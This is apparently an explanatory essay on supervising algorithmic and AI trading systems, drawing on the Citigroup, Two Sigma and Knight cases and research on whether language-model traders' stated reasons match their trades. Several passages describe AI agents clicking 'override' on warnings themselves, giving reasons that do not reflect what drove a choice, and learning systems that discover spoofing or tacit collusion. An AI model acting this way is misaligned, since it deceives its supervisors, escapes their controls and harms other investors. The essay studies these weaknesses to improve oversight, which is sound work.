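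Automatic controls stopped most of the basket. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, cancelled orders worth $248 billion. Another $7 billion failed because of missing data and closed markets, and later controls suspended $163 billion. Together these amounts make up 94% of the basket, but the $24.6 billion left to trade was more than 400 times the intended sale. The trading algorithm was spreading its orders over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

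Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident, and London later added one at $4 billion. That limit alone would still let through a basket 50 times larger than the trader intended, so the firm also needs tighter limits on individual orders. It reduced one of these from $2 billion to $250 million.

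The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that regulators and Citigroup's own auditors had repeatedly criticised the brokerage's trading controls since 2018. The PRA fined the brokerage £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The PRA's enforcement action was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), whose barrister Tom Ogg advised the PRA.

### Two Sigma, 2021 to 2023

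The third case involved Two Sigma, an American investment firm that uses models to predict how securities will perform. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that one of the firm's developers secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly told the firm that the models were producing unique forecasts, when his changes had made them copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The SEC says this cost some clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid, while the developer received millions of dollars in performance pay.

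ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports that staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of model settings, which made such changes possible. It also reports that, according to the SEC, Two Sigma took four years to deal with the problem. The firm could have required a second person to approve every change. In a 2023 court filing, the developer denied responsibility for the losses, blamed the firm's weak controls and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. If that practice was common, an unapproved change would not have looked suspicious to his colleagues.

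Copied forecasts are harmful even when they are good. Suppose two models each have a typical error of 10. A firm that believes their errors are unrelated expects the average of the two forecasts to have a typical error of about 7.1. If one model secretly copies the other, the average still has an error of 10. If the firm sizes its bets by precision (one divided by the squared error), it would then bet twice as much as it should.

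### Would learning make these weaknesses worse?

None of these failures came from a learning system that staff could not understand. Staff would probably have taken longer to find the cause of a failure in such a system, but they can delay the search if they disconnect the system first.

A more serious difference is that Knight's router was filling customers' orders, each for a definite number of shares, so a simple program could have compared the shares ordered with the shares traded. The SEC criticised Knight for having no such check. A learning system that decides how much to buy has no customer's order to compare with its trades, so supervisors can check it only against limits they set themselves.

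The Citigroup trader noticed the error because they knew roughly what the position should be. When a learning system chooses the positions, staff who have seen many surprising trades turn out well could be slow to react to a bad one. Warnings also lose their value if an AI agent fills in the order form and can click "override" itself, because a person may never see them.

Changes like those alleged at Two Sigma would be harder to notice in models that keep learning. A firm can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's settings, which changes whenever anybody alters them. If the model is supposed to stay fixed, any new fingerprint needs an explanation. But if the model retrains every night, its fingerprint changes anyway, and reviewers have to compare its behaviour instead. They could look for models whose forecasts have become suspiciously similar, but models that nobody has tampered with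 may also become more similar if they learn from the same data.

### What each layer of supervision needs to know

A firm can supervise a trading system at several points, and only some of them require understanding why the system trades as it does.

| Layer | What it does | Does it require the system's reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order goes out | Rejects orders that are too large, too far from the market price or duplicated | No |
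| Live monitoring | Alerts staff to unusual orders, positions or losses | Not to raise an alert, but often to decide whether a strange trade is a mistake |
| Kill switch | Cancels waiting orders and prevents new ones | Not to stop the system, but often to decide whether to restart it |
| Review afterwards | Looks for the cause of a failure and for misconduct | Often |

The law concentrates on checks that don't depend on knowing why an order was placed. Under the US market access rule, brokers must have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule also covers customers who direct their own trading through a broker's access to an exchange. Orders from an investment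 fund's AI system therefore have to pass the broker's controls, even if the broker knows nothing about how the system works.

The PRA's rules require suitable trading limits, measures to prevent erroneous orders, full testing and proper monitoring. The FCA has a similar rule on erroneous orders and disorderly markets. Testing must cover both the systems and the connections between them. The PRA judged Citigroup's testing insufficient because the bank had tested its systems one at a time and had not followed an order through all of them.

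Much of the UK's approach comes from MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. The detailed EU rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in 2018, require firms to be able to cancel all their waiting orders at once and to generate real-time alerts within five seconds. They also require compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. A firm could therefore meet this requirement with a neural network even if nobody could explain its individual trades.

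Limits still need people to maintain them. Citigroup had a control that suspended an order when the share's price moved by 5%. The firm raised the threshold to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it again until after the basket error. Knight capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders.

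Live monitoring depends on how many alerts a person can handle. Citigroup's covering team received 284 alerts in about six seconds. Reading them at ten seconds each would have taken 47 minutes, but the orders were live for only 14 minutes. Software could help by grouping related alerts and putting the largest orders first. After an error in 2018 that cost $2.7 million, Citigroup had already recognised that its monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size. Filtering out alerts is riskier. In 2022, another team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders.

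A kill switch works faster when a firm decides in advance what will trigger it. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when losses exceeded a limit. It had no similar shutdown for the router, even though multiple strategies depended on it.

Supervisors most need to know why a system made a trade when they review it afterwards. Knight's engineers could explain what had gone wrong and remove the old code. If a learning system makes a costly trade that nobody can explain, the firm can tighten its limits but may not know whether it has fixed the fault. Records from ordinary days help only a little, because in a calm market a trader who would panic in a crisis can behave exactly like one who would not.

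### Do a language model's stated reasons help?

A supervisor can read a language-model trader's reasons before an order goes out, but those reasons are useful only if they match what the model does. Ouyang and Sui tested this in their simulated markets by counting words about buying and selling in the plans agents wrote before trading. Agents whose plans leaned towards buying were about 21 percentage points more likely to be net buyers than agents with neutral plans.

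This link is far too strong to be due to chance, but many orders may still not have followed the plan. Counting words is also crude, and could classify "do not buy" as an intention to buy. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the written reasoning causes the trades, but their regressions can't show this because the same recent prices could have influenced both the plan and the order.

The texts may still contain useful warnings. When prices were above fundamental value, the agents more often wrote that the shares were overpriced but that they hoped to sell them at a profit. A supervisor could search for such statements, which human speculators seldom put in writing for their employers.

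*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested agents in live markets and found that delaying their decisions made their results worse, so the trades must have depended on current information. It also used a language model to classify the agents' written reasons, which often mentioned price momentum when the agents were analysing past prices. The classification shows which topics came up, but not which of them changed a trade.

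A better test is to change a suspected cause of the decision and see whether the decision changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) did this with a model that chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and gave its popularity as the reason. The model picked the show in all 30 attempts when it was first on the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last. The show's popularity was the same throughout, so its position mattered much more than the stated reason. If a trading model recommends the first share on a list and cites the company's strong earnings, a supervisor could shuffle the list and ask again.

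Tests of this kind can also make explanations more reliable. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) studied systems that sort alerts about possible money laundering. It removed important evidence and checked whether the explanation changed accordingly. A system that only retrieved relevant documents scored 0.57 for faithfulness, while one that also checked how its decision would change under different facts scored 0.76. Even with the higher score, an investigator would still have to check important explanations against the evidence.

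The reason for each trade can be accurate and still miss a danger in the whole portfolio. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) reports an experiment with 51 shares in which the models justified holding shares that tended to move together, and a separate risk program then cut these positions. Suppose an agent puts 10% of an account into each of five bank shares, and each share typically moves by 2% a day. If the shares moved independently, together they would typically change the account's value by about 0.45% a day. With a correlation of 0.8 between the shares, the figure is 0.92%. All five explanations could be sensible, yet the total risk would be about twice what the agent expects if it treats the shares as independent.

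Asking for a longer explanation may not help. *The Price of Thought* (2026) points out that a model can write a longer analysis and still make the same trade or a worse one. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what AI systems do.

The model's stated reasons are therefore more useful for choosing which trades to investigate than for approving them. A supervisor who lifts a limit because the model's argument sounds convincing has turned a fixed limit into one that a persuasive argument can remove.

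### What hard limits cannot detect

Because explanations can be unreliable, a firm might ignore them and rely on hard limits. This would be a good defence against accidents. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If software had stopped the router when those positions reached $100 million, the same percentage loss would have been about $7 million. The limit would have worked equally well whether the orders came from old code, a typing mistake or a neural network. Limits would not guarantee a small loss, because prices can jump before a firm can sell. Very tight limits also block good trades.

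But limits do little against spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders she intends to cancel. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes an SEC case involving thinly traded shares, whose best available price can move after only a few orders. The trader allegedly placed the misleading orders through one broker and profited through three accounts at another. Each broker could see only half the scheme, and neither half needed an unusually large order.

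Detecting manipulation is therefore a separate job from preventing errors, and a firm can fail at either. In August 2022, three months after the basket error, the FCA fined the same Citigroup brokerage £12.6 million over its surveillance for market abuse. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) concerned the duty to detect and report suspicious trading, not the basket error.

Surveillance software can search for suspicious patterns without evidence of anyone's intent. It might flag large buy orders that a trader cancels right after selling shares. But honest market makers also cancel many orders, so investigators have to find out what the flagged orders were for. They can question a human trader and read her messages. If a learning system discovered the pattern through trial and error, there may be no message or line of code that mentions misleading anyone.

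The firm could still retrain a copy of the system in a simulated market where waiting orders don't affect prices. If the copy doesn't learn to place and cancel these orders, they were probably profitable because they affected prices. This would be evidence of what the system had learned to exploit, although a court might not treat it as proof of intent.

Collusion is even less likely to trigger a limit. Learning programs that collude without communicating send smaller orders than competing programs would, so they stay well within any size cap. Loss limits would not stop them either, because the programs profit and other investors bear the losses.
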